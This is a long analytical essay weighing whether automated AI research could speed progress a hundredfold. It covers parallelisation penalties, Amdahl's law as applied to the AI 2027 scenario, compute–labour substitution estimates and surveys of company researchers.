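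Running a copy faster avoids the penalty for adding parallel copies, because a fast copy can use each result in its next step. At a λ of 0.5, one copy at a hundred times human speed is worth as much as 10,000 copies at human speed. Thirty copies at thirty times human speed count as about 164 researchers (30 × √30), compared with 900 if there were no penalty.

The penalty also determines whether a company should give up copies for speed. By Steinhardt's rule, making each copy s times faster divides the number of copies by s^1.5, so the value of the whole workforce changes by a factor of

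s × s^(−1.5λ) = s^(1 − 1.5λ)

The company gains from speed if λ is below two-thirds and loses if it is above. If each of the 2 million instances ran 14 times faster, which is the gap between OpenAI's two speeds, about 40,000 instances would remain, and together they would do only about a quarter as much thinking. At a λ of 0.5 they would still be worth nearly twice as much as the original 2 million, while at 0.8 they would be worth about 40% less. This illustration combines two rough rules, but it shows why forecasters who expect a strong parallelisation penalty care so much about serial speed.

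The same uncertainty affects published scenarios. In *AI 2027*, a company runs 330,000 AI researchers at 57 times human speed by October 2027. If each copy counts in full, they do as much thinking in a month as 1,000 people would do in about 1,600 years. At a λ of 0.5, the figure falls to about 86 years. That is still a great deal of thought, but the company has only a month's computing power for that month's experiments.

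Evidence on the value of λ is poor. Chan and colleagues average estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for three areas of AI research and get 1.40. Taken literally, that means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, so there would be no penalty. But computing power was also growing over the same period, and Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from it. Ho and Whitfill also counted researchers from the names on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. None of these fields ever had a thousandfold increase in researchers, and even a correct λ might not hold at that scale, because a field can usefully employ only so many researchers at one time, as Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

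### Does speed divide the calendar?

Nesov's argument for serial speed is more about theory than about the number of researchers. He argues that once AI systems can do research without getting stuck, they "accelerate history", reaching a result in the time people would have needed divided by the systems' speed. At a hundred times human speed, they would take six months to work out a theory that would have taken people fifty years. He expects AI systems to go in only months from barely managing research to never needing human help, and their speed to keep rising.

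The division works only if the whole field speeds up. Past progress came from many people building on one another's results, and a single fast thinker would not reproduce it. On the numbers above, this is not a serious obstacle, because 40,000 fast instances would outnumber the staff of all the leading companies.

Another commenter objected with an example from chess. A chess program's Elo rating rises only with the logarithm of its thinking time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Going from 50 to 100 times human speed would therefore add only about as many points as going from one to two. The commenter added that research may gain even less than chess from extra thinking time if it needs experimental data that arrive at a fixed rate, because most of the extra thinking would then go into simulations.

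The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If each doubling of thinking time added 60 points, a hundredfold increase would add about 400, enough to turn an even match into ten-to-one odds. Whether that is a small return depends on what one wants from the extra time.

Nesov replied that diminishing returns happen over time, so progress can be measured in time. He wrote that the theory of 2110 may not be much more impressive than the theory of 2100, but both are far ahead of the theory of 2030, and getting either in 2031 would be a very large jump. This is a good answer to the first half of the objection, because human researchers also find that good ideas become scarcer, and any estimate of when they would reach a result already includes that slowdown. The critic agreed that AI could speed history up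 and disputed only how sudden and how orderly the change would be.

The reply does not address the fixed supply of data. Human theorists working between 2030 and 2110 would have eighty years of new experiments to learn from, while AI systems doing the same work in one year would have one year's worth. The gap is wider in AI research, because forecasts of human progress usually assume that the stock of chips keeps growing. Nesov's division is therefore most plausible for mathematics and for ideas about AI that a good enough thinker could work out from existing results.

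## How much of AI research must be sped up before the whole goes a hundred times faster?

Faster thinking shortens only the steps that consist of thinking. Computer engineers know the same limit from machines with many processors, where part of a program still has to run one step at a time. They calculate it with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest keeps its old pace, then

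overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Inside the brackets, 1 − p is the time the unchanged steps take and p/s is the time the sped-up steps now take, both as fractions of the original total time. The figures in the table are calculated from the formula as an illustration and do not describe any real company.

| Share of the work sped up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
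|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

AI research can go a hundred times faster overall only if at least 99% of the work is sped up, however fast that part becomes. If that part goes exactly a hundred times faster, all of the work must be sped up. In a project that now takes a year, the steps that can't be sped up could take at most about three and a half days in total. A week's wait for an outside supplier would limit the overall speed-up to 52 times, even if everything else were instant.

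The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the list of steps stays the same. An AI company fits the first assumption only loosely, because its teams work in parallel. Several forecasters reject the second, because researchers who can think much faster would probably change how they do research.

### A bet against the law

In April 2025, Steve Newman applied the law to the scenario *AI 2027* in a post on his newsletter Second Thoughts, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. For the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues first estimated how long people would need for each stage with no help from AI and no extra chips. Going from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researcher would take 3.4 years. An AI vastly better than that researcher would take another 19 years, and one much better than people at every mental task another 95. They then divided these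 times by progress multipliers, which were 5 at the first milestone, the superhuman coder, and 25, 250 and 2,000 at the next three.

These stages add up to about 117 years of human work, which the multipliers shorten to a year or two. If a few tasks that are hard to speed up held the multiplier at 10, the same work would take about 12 years.

Newman argued that such multipliers are possible only if nearly every detail of the work speeds up. Besides designing, running and analyzing experiments, he listed:

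- collecting and cleaning data
- designing evaluations
- managing training runs
- safety evaluations
- "vibe checks", in which people try a model and judge how it feels to use

He expected the list to grow. Coding, business planning and legal analysis may each need their own ways of generating training data and judging a model's answers, probably with help from experts in those fields. If nobody can reliably judge answers to a subjective question, speeding up other parts of the research will not quickly make models better at answering it.

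In the discussion under the post, he supposed that AI R&D consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and that AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little help with the other ten. Those ten would make up at least 1% of the work, so progress could be at most a hundred times faster. He added that in practice engineers often run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a system just twice as fast, and he called a forecast of a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection".

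### Better experiments instead of faster ones

Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected this objection. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments far better than people do but does nothing to speed up the coding and running of them, which takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's law would allow at most a doubling. But more valuable experiments multiply progress directly, so if q is the gain in the value of an average experiment, then

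progress multiplier = q / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes part of the work a hundred times faster and the rest stays at its current speed. For a hundredfold speedup overall, the whole must then become faster by a further factor, q, of about 50 if that part is half of the work, 11 if it is 90%, and 2 if it is 99%.

Estimates of how large q could become are guesswork. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who answered Newman at length, guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median one. An AI two such gaps above the best employee would use it a hundred times as well as that employee. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, the estimated gain from choosing experiments as well as the best researcher was only 3.25 times. The same extrapolation from 3.25 gives about 11, just enough for a hundredfold multiplier if AI also made 90% of the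 work a hundred times faster. Greenblatt extrapolates because he sees no sign of the gains slowing within the human range, but nobody has evidence from beyond that range.

In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman showed how such gains might combine. By the end of *AI 2027*, research goes 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. That could happen if AI systems chose experiments ten times as valuable, learned five times as much from each, avoided bugs that would have wasted half of them, and needed one twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment (10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500). The first three would be enough for a hundredfold speedup. Newman thought any one of the four would be a remarkable achievement. All four make experiments more productive, so they would do little to speed up the other activities on his list.

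This was his main reason for rejecting the reply. A gain in one factor multiplies the whole only if progress is the product of a few factors, and he thought AI research had too many different activities for that. He also expected skill at choosing experiments to come well after skill at carrying them out. Lifland disagreed on both points. He considered research taste a general skill that raises the value of many activities at once, and he asked for examples of research activities that need unrelated skills. He added that a research team can shift effort away from slow tasks.

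If AI takes over half of the work and the staff shift their effort to the other half, output doubles, as the law predicts. The team can exceed that prediction only if it changes how it does the research, for example by putting ten times as much thought into each experiment so that it needs fewer of them.

### What full automation means

Newman had argued that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone in *AI 2027*. He had taken a "superhuman AI researcher" to be a system that excels at what people with that job title do, which would leave other activities to hold progress back. Greenblatt explained that each milestone is defined by the AI's weakest relevant ability, so a superhuman AI researcher has to outdo people at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. Newman then withdrew his claim in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*.

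Greenblatt also redid the calculation with 200 activities. If an AI is only as good as people at the last ten but works 30 times as fast, the limit on the overall speed-up rises from 100 to 3,000. He concluded that an argument against a thousandfold speed-up has to rest on a shortage of computing power, because a shortage of skill is impossible by definition. He still thought *AI 2027*'s multipliers were too high and its estimates of the human-only time somewhat too long.

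The reply is correct, but if full automation means that AI can do everything, it arrives only when AI can do the tasks that are hardest to automate. Newman said that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. Lifland's own argument supports the same conclusion. He doubts that AI will master coding long before other skills, because months-long coding projects are full of vague decisions that can't be checked quickly. A superhuman coder would then be close to a general intelligence, and people would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help.

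The definition also covers less than Newman's list. Lifland said the forecast counts everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research ability, but data collection "should be treated separately". If a company had to wait for outsiders to produce data, its models would improve more slowly than the multiplier implies. Greenblatt expects this to matter little. Newman asked whether an AI doing research would have to be superhuman at creative writing to make later models better at it, and Greenblatt replied that human researchers do not need to be great writers for that either. He thought the text already on the internet would be enough. He made an exception for expertise in getting data from people, though he did not expect developers to need such data in the end.

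One commenter on the follow-up post argued for large speed-ups with a thought experiment. The commenter imagined an AI company with OpenAI's computing power but only 300 employees, all ordinary American machine-learning researchers who think a hundred times more slowly than normal. This company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. If worse and slower researchers can slow progress that much, better and faster ones should speed it up by a similar amount.

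But under Amdahl's law, slowing down part of the work can change the total time far more than speeding it up. If thinking takes half of the time and goes a hundred times slower, the whole takes about 50 times as long. If thinking goes a hundred times faster, the whole takes about half as long. Even a person who believes that thinking is only half of the work should therefore expect the slow company to fall far behind, so the thought experiment doesn't show which of the two views is right. The commenter acknowledged that slowdowns and speedups might not have symmetric effects but doubted that the difference would be large. Newman replied that his doubts came mostly from activities other than thinking, coding and analyzing data.

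### When AI does only part of the job

Until AI research is fully automated, people still do some of the work, and Amdahl's law applies in its ordinary form. By that law, the fivefold gain that Kokotajlo and colleagues expect from a superhuman coder would require AI to do 80% of the work instantly. Second Thoughts argues that even this would not be enough. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and progress also depends on chips and data, so staff who get five times as much done do not make progress five times faster. To speed up progress fivefold, the coder would have to do far more than 80% of the work or help people choose better experiments.

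Greenblatt and Thane Ruthenis, another critic of fast forecasts, disputed the size of the gain at this stage in January 2025, in the comments on Newman's earlier post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. Greenblatt saw about a 20% chance that within two years AI would do the vast majority of a research engineer's job and make OpenAI's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. His estimate was for research labour, and he accepted that a shortage of chips might keep progress itself from speeding up nearly as much. Ruthenis thought that AI short of general intelligence could perhaps double research labour but not multiply it by ten.

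Ruthenis divided the labour into four kinds:

1. routine software engineering
2. system design and improvements to algorithms, of medium difficulty
3. new ideas for making AI more capable
4. strategic decisions about which ideas and designs to commit to

In his account, the fourth kind limits the overall speed. Senior researchers decide by thinking, talking to one another, looking at the results of major experiments, and choosing from a pool of untested ideas. AI could deliver the results sooner, but he expected chips to be the main constraint on those experiments. He did not expect AI short of general intelligence to improve the ideas or replace the senior researchers' thinking. By Amdahl's law, a twofold limit means that the work AI cannot speed up takes half of the time. Greenblatt's tenfold gain requires that share to be at most a tenth, but neither of them had measured it.

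Ruthenis also argued that if AI companies were short of engineering, they had the money to hire enough engineers to end the shortage. He added that tricks which work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so running more small experiments would not help much.

Greenblatt answered that engineering makes up most of the labour. People with relevant experience had mostly told him that taste matters somewhat, that many researchers have it, and that quick execution matters at least as much. AI companies also seem to want good engineers as much as research scientists. Engineers who cost almost nothing and work around the clock at ten times the speed would be worth far more than ordinary hires, and they could also rewrite experiments to use fewer chips. He estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, working a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000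 a year, roughly what one employee costs. He expected AI systems to be very fast engineers and passable at directing experiments, so people would have to step in less often.

The hiring argument is weaker than it looks because the parallelisation penalty would apply to ten new engineers but not to one engineer working ten times as fast. But Greenblatt's evidence about taste came from conversations, and people who run experiments all day may underrate the importance of decisions that someone else made for them.

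Their positions are closer on what happens later. Ruthenis wrote that an AI that could improve ideas, or reliably pick out the best ones, would be a general intelligence able to replace all human mental work. His limit of two therefore allows a hundredfold speed-up once such an AI exists, but it implies that nearly all of the acceleration would come at the end, with little warning from earlier gains.

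### The abilities Ruthenis called absent

Ruthenis doubted that such a system was near because he saw almost no progress from GPT-3 to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in four abilities. In his view, AI systems did not innovate, did not work reliably, failed at problems that did not fit a familiar template, and gained much less than people do from extra time. Kokotajlo replied that an ability can improve steadily and still look absent until it nears the human level. He pointed to METR's tests, in which the best models matched professionals on tasks that took about an hour and were improving quickly.

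Kokotajlo was right about the length of tasks. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, software tasks that take humans at least 16 hours. METR considers its tests unreliable above that length. AI systems have also produced original proofs, so Ruthenis's claim that no innovation had ever come from a language model no longer holds.

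Judgement has improved less clearly. By August 2026, a commenter had revisited the four abilities and found that models were far more reliable, though still brittle, and had made a lot of progress on unfamiliar problems, especially in mathematics. The commenter still saw poor research taste and strongly diminishing returns to extra time. Newman mostly agreed. He thought AI progress was closer to his fast scenario from January 2025 than to the slow one, but that models still lacked taste and high-level judgement.

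These are two people's impressions, and METR's well-defined software tasks are weak evidence about strategic decisions. Still, this evidence suggests that the gains have come mainly in Ruthenis's first two kinds of work, with less in the fourth, which matters most for his estimate.

### Steps that take calendar time

Some steps would take time even if AI could do everything researchers do. The longest is the main training run, which now lasts about three months. If a company that now trains one new leading model a year used AI to cut the time for all its other work to zero, it could produce a new model every three months, only four times as often. A hundredfold speed-up would require a training run of less than four days, about a twenty-fifth as long as today's.

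Forethought considers the length of training runs and the fixed supply of chips for experiments the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. It suggests that better algorithms could shorten training runs by reaching the same ability with less computation. If part of each efficiency gain goes into shorter runs, the runs can shrink as progress speeds up.

A company can use a more efficient algorithm to train the same model sooner or a better model in the same time, and Forethought notes that developers have generally preferred the better model. Making a training run 25 times shorter would use up about 2.3 years of software progress at Forethought's estimate of one doubling of efficiency every six months, or 1.4 years at Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gain each year. The company would give up this progress only once, and could make it up sooner as research accelerates. If software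 were already improving ten times faster, that would take two or three months. It could take longer if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some algorithms help mainly in very large runs, since a four-day run does much less computation than a three-month one on the same chips.

Companies can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on particular tasks, prompting it better or giving it tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped as much in a particular field as five times more training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundred times more. These gains don't require a new three-month run, but it is unclear how many a company could add to the same model before it had to train another.

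One commenter under Newman's post suggested that AI researchers could avoid slow methods altogether, as aircraft engineers did. Evolution took millions of years to produce birds, but engineers never considered methods that take that long. AI researchers might likewise look only for ideas they can test quickly on small models. The commenter conceded that they might still need one or two large runs at the end to put everything together. Even if there were only one such run and it took three months, ten years' worth of progress could be sped up at most 40 times.

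Another commenter pointed out that large training runs also need technicians on site to replace failed parts, and that software may not detect which failures have damaged the training. By the commenter's account, such problems stretched OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run from the planned month or two to more than a year. AI systems could probably diagnose faults faster than people, but they would need robots to swap a server.

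Some knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which began about twenty years ago and has advanced by watching each version on the road. When Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco for idle cars, the cars honked at one another through the night, which nobody had foreseen. Newman doubts that an AI company could quickly reach superhuman ability in every field on simulated tests alone, with no time to run a business or work with biologists.

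The objection is much weaker for AI research itself. An AI company uses an AI researcher in-house, so it can see within days whether the system's code runs and whether its ideas improve a model. Slow feedback from the outside world is therefore more likely to delay AI that excels at everything than AI that excels at AI research.

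## Can more thinking make up for a fixed supply of computing power?

Amdahl's law takes the list of steps as given, but a company with far more thinking to spend could change the list. It could plan each experiment for longer, run it on a smaller model, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and so learn more from the same chips. Forecasters of fast and slow progress disagree mainly about how far this exchange can go. Economists have a standard formula for such exchanges, which they usually apply to workers and machines:

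pace = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and the pace is the speed of software progress. Each equals 1 today, so a pace of 6 means six times today's speed. The weight a measures how much compute matters at the starting point. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute or 1% more labour raises the pace by about 0.5%.

The exponent ρ (rho) determines how well one input can stand in for the other. If ρ is 1, the two are interchangeable, and enough thinking could replace the chips entirely. If ρ is 0, every doubling of labour multiplies the pace by the same factor, so the pace has no upper limit. If ρ is negative, adding labour can raise the pace only up to a ceiling, just as hiring bakers without buying ovens raises a bakery's output only until the ovens are always full.

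Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how strongly a firm shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, the firm uses about 5% more compute per worker. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose a is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and the company gets no more chips. With 100 times as much labour, L^ρ is about 0.40, the sum in the brackets is 0.70, and 0.70^(−5) is about 6, so progress is about six times faster. A 900-fold increase in labour makes it about ten times faster. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Tom Davidson gives this ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

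The table shows the formula's results for other values of ρ, holding a at 0.5 and the stock of chips fixed. The 20,000-fold column corresponds to a company with 1,000 researchers that gains the work of 20 million, the amount Chan and colleagues estimate one developer's chips could supply.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | 900 times | 20,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
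| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 17 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 13 | 26 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 17 | 44 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 141 | No limit |

Software progress can go a hundred times faster only if ρ is about −0.15 or higher. Reaching that speed would take almost unlimited labour if ρ is −0.15, and about 660,000 times today's labour if ρ is −0.1. Of the values −0.15, −0.1 and 0, 20 million AI researchers are enough only at 0, assuming they never duplicate one another's work.

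The weight a matters as much as ρ, although forecasters discuss it less. At a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if compute has a weight of one-half, about 8 if the weight is two-thirds, and 243 if it is one-third. With a weight of two-thirds, a ceiling of 100 requires a ρ of about −0.09. Two-thirds is a reasonable guess. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals its weight, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. That estimate is a rough guide because it covers whole models and not only experiments.

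### Do estimates from factories apply to AI research?

Nobody had estimated ρ for AI research when Davidson wrote his note in April 2025. Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7 between workers and machines, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would soon run short of compute. That σ corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

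Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these numbers. The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an AI workforce would change it by several orders of magnitude. Economists chose the formula largely because its mathematics is convenient, and as far as he knows nobody has tested it over such a range. This is a good reason to doubt a precise ceiling, but it applies equally to high and low values of ρ.

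The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers of the same kind. AI researchers could be better and faster as well as more numerous, and Davidson expects gains in quality and speed to run into the compute limit less quickly than gains in number. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher ρ. To explain this, Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones (2003), who suggested that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well until they invent production methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital. AI researchers who think fast might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

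His next argument takes K to be experiments rather than chips. Better algorithms let a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips, so both inputs would grow during a software explosion. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, perhaps 1% as large, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

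The reason Davidson ranks highest, in his own rough ordering, is that AI can be improved by several routes, and some of these, such as scaffolding or extrapolating results from small models, need few large experiments. The formula treats research as only as strong as its weakest link, but a company that can choose among routes will take the one on which labour replaces compute most easily.

Davidson also argues that a low ceiling is implausible. He asks how many times faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today. He finds any answer below 10 implausible and any answer below 30 somewhat implausible, which leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. Because he derives ρ from an intuition about the ceiling, the formula adds no independent evidence. A sceptic who thinks the ceiling is 5 can derive a ρ of −0.4 in the same way, and Davidson accepts that this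 position is viable.

Davidson's final estimate is a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the limit on compute. He defines the explosion as a gain of at least 100,000 times in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Aschenbrenner expected the same gain in a year. It requires an average speed-up of only five to ten times, so a person could accept Davidson's estimate and still think a hundredfold speed-up very unlikely.

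The exact value of ρ makes a considerable difference to whether a hundredfold speed-up is possible, although Davidson also argues that it matters little early on, while AI adds no more than a thousand times the human labour. With 900 times the labour, research runs 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 30 times as fast if ρ is 0.

### What should K count?

Commenters on Davidson's note argued that the formula was too pessimistic. One imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. That researcher could apply the same formula and conclude that unlimited help would make his work only about four times faster, yet real AI companies work far more than four times as fast as he would. The formula's ceiling therefore depends on the assumption that neither labour nor compute is badly short today. Davidson defended that assumption by noting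 that AI companies spend heavily on both.

The same critic argued that compute and labour have not behaved like strong complements. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude and the labour at the frontier by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would by now be a severe bottleneck, and companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. Instead, that share has grown. Davidson found this a convincing argument against the simple formula and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

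But the history looks different if K counts only experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Companies have scaled up their largest runs at least about as fast as they have added chips, so the number of these experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude. On this view, companies must spend more and more on compute to keep that number constant. The commenter thought results from smaller but still very large experiments would probably carry over to the largest runs. If they did not, a company could settle for a smaller training run and do its research near that size, giving up some immediate ability in exchange for faster progress.

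### The record of four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ from the records of AI companies. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do, in which case σ can be inferred from how the company responded to changing prices. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages over the period, so they looked at how much more compute the companies bought per employee.

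When they treated compute itself as the input, they estimated a σ of 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58% more compute per employee. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes, and the formula would have no ceiling.

They then repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, where each experiment uses compute in proportion to the company's training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

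The two results conflict because the growing share of money that companies spent on compute can be read as a response to a falling price or to a rising one. A unit of compute became much cheaper, which suggests that companies were substituting towards it. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, which suggests that companies could not easily do without such experiments.

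Whitfill and Wu also tried other samples and methods:

| Data and method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay levels used to correct for outside influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

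Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case they tried, but the fourth row is an exception because its σ of 0.89 makes labour and compute complements. This σ gives a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of roughly 300 on the speed-up. A hundredfold speed-up is still possible, but only with an enormous increase in labour.

The data are weak. No company publishes how much compute it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They call this their coarsest variable. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. One reader calculated that the paper's method puts the cost of OpenAI's 2024 research compute at about $30 million,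 although the company spent at least $1 billion. The reply was that an error of constant size cancels out, which is true, but the error has probably changed in size over ten years.

The constant ratio most undermines the estimate for near-frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of these experiments that could be run is the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, so the very close fit they report, which explains 98% of the variation, is partly automatic.

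A σ of zero is also hard to believe because it implies that extra researchers would have been useless to a company whose supply of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, yet these companies kept hiring at high salaries. The estimate of 2.58 is doubtful too. If compute alone were the right input, the size of the largest training runs should not affect the estimate, but taking it into account changes the estimate completely. The paper's results can be used to support either side of the forecasting debate, and they do little to show which is right.

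### Five researchers' guesses

Davidson and his critics argue about unlimited labour, which nobody has experienced. The survey of five AI company researchers that Kokotajlo and Lifland used in their forecast considered a more limited case, in which each employee has 30 copies working at 30 times human speed. The copies have the same skills as the staff and run on extra chips, while the supply of chips for experiments and training grows at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the researchers' individual answers, from interviews in March 2024. The interviewers asked how much faster a past project would have gone, how long several years of AI progress would take, and how much the company could gain by using its experiment compute better.

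| Researcher | One past project | AI progress as a whole | Gains from better use of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 1.5 times over 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times over 30 years' worth | 5–30% from each improvement |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times | 1.5–2 times from avoiding bugs, and similar gains elsewhere |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 20 times | 10 times from smaller experiments, 10–100 times from better priorities |
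| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' worth, about 3 times over 10 years' worth | 2–5 times each from avoiding bugs and from better design |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years' worth, 5–10 times over 10 years' worth | 5–20% from each improvement |

These answers can be placed on the curve, though only as an illustration. If hardware supplies half of progress and keeps its old pace, an overall speed-up of 5, roughly the middle of the answers, means that software goes about nine times faster. With 900 times the labour and equal weights, that implies a ρ a little below −0.2, close to the lower end of Davidson's range. An overall speed-up of 1.5 implies a ρ of about −1, and a speed-up of 20 implies a ρ above zero, so the five researchers disagree nearly as much as the economists do.

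Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said the queue for compute was already full, so more ideas would only lengthen it. Researchers who expected small gains argued that good staff already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone could choose. Those who expected large gains pointed to other kinds of waste, such as an experiment that works perfectly but answers the wrong question. One researcher thought the value of experiments follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than all the rest, so better choices could bring large gains.

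They also disagreed about small experiments. Better code would make these much easier to run, because programming time limits them more than chips do. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which made models such as GPT-4 much more helpful, might have done nothing for GPT-2. Another pointed out that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular tasks, takes little compute, so a company with abundant labour could produce many more specialised models.

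The individual estimates are hard to reconcile. Multiplying even the lowest of researcher 3's gains (2 × 2 × 10 × 10) gives 400 times, but that researcher expected progress to go only 20 times faster. Researcher 5's gains multiply to about 1.5, well below the estimate of 5 to 10 for ten years' worth of progress. Either people guess inconsistently or the gains overlap. In both cases, the numbers give little support to forecasts that multiply several improvements together, as Newman did to explain how *AI 2027* could reach 2,500.

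Forethought warns that the sample was small and came from the interviewers' own contacts, who probably expect faster progress than most researchers. The interviews also took place before companies had AI agents that could run experiments, and the copies in the scenario were no cleverer than the staff they replaced. Still, none of the five estimated that 900 times the labour would speed up AI progress by anything close to a hundredfold.

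### Companies with the same chips and slower minds

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland have worked out a fuller version of the slow-company argument that a commenter put to Newman. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies with the same total amount of compute, 10 million chip-years:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
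|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, with 200,000 AI researchers running at 50 times human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks slower staff would cripple a company but faster staff would hardly help it has to explain why the benefits of speed would stop at today's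 human level.

They anticipate several explanations, including the parallelisation penalty, which they allow for by giving AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff but making SlowCorp only five times smaller. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than a high average, in which case lacking them would hurt SlowCorp more than an entirely excellent staff would help AutomatedCorp. And a person can do more than 50 times as much in a year as in a week, because starting a task takes time.

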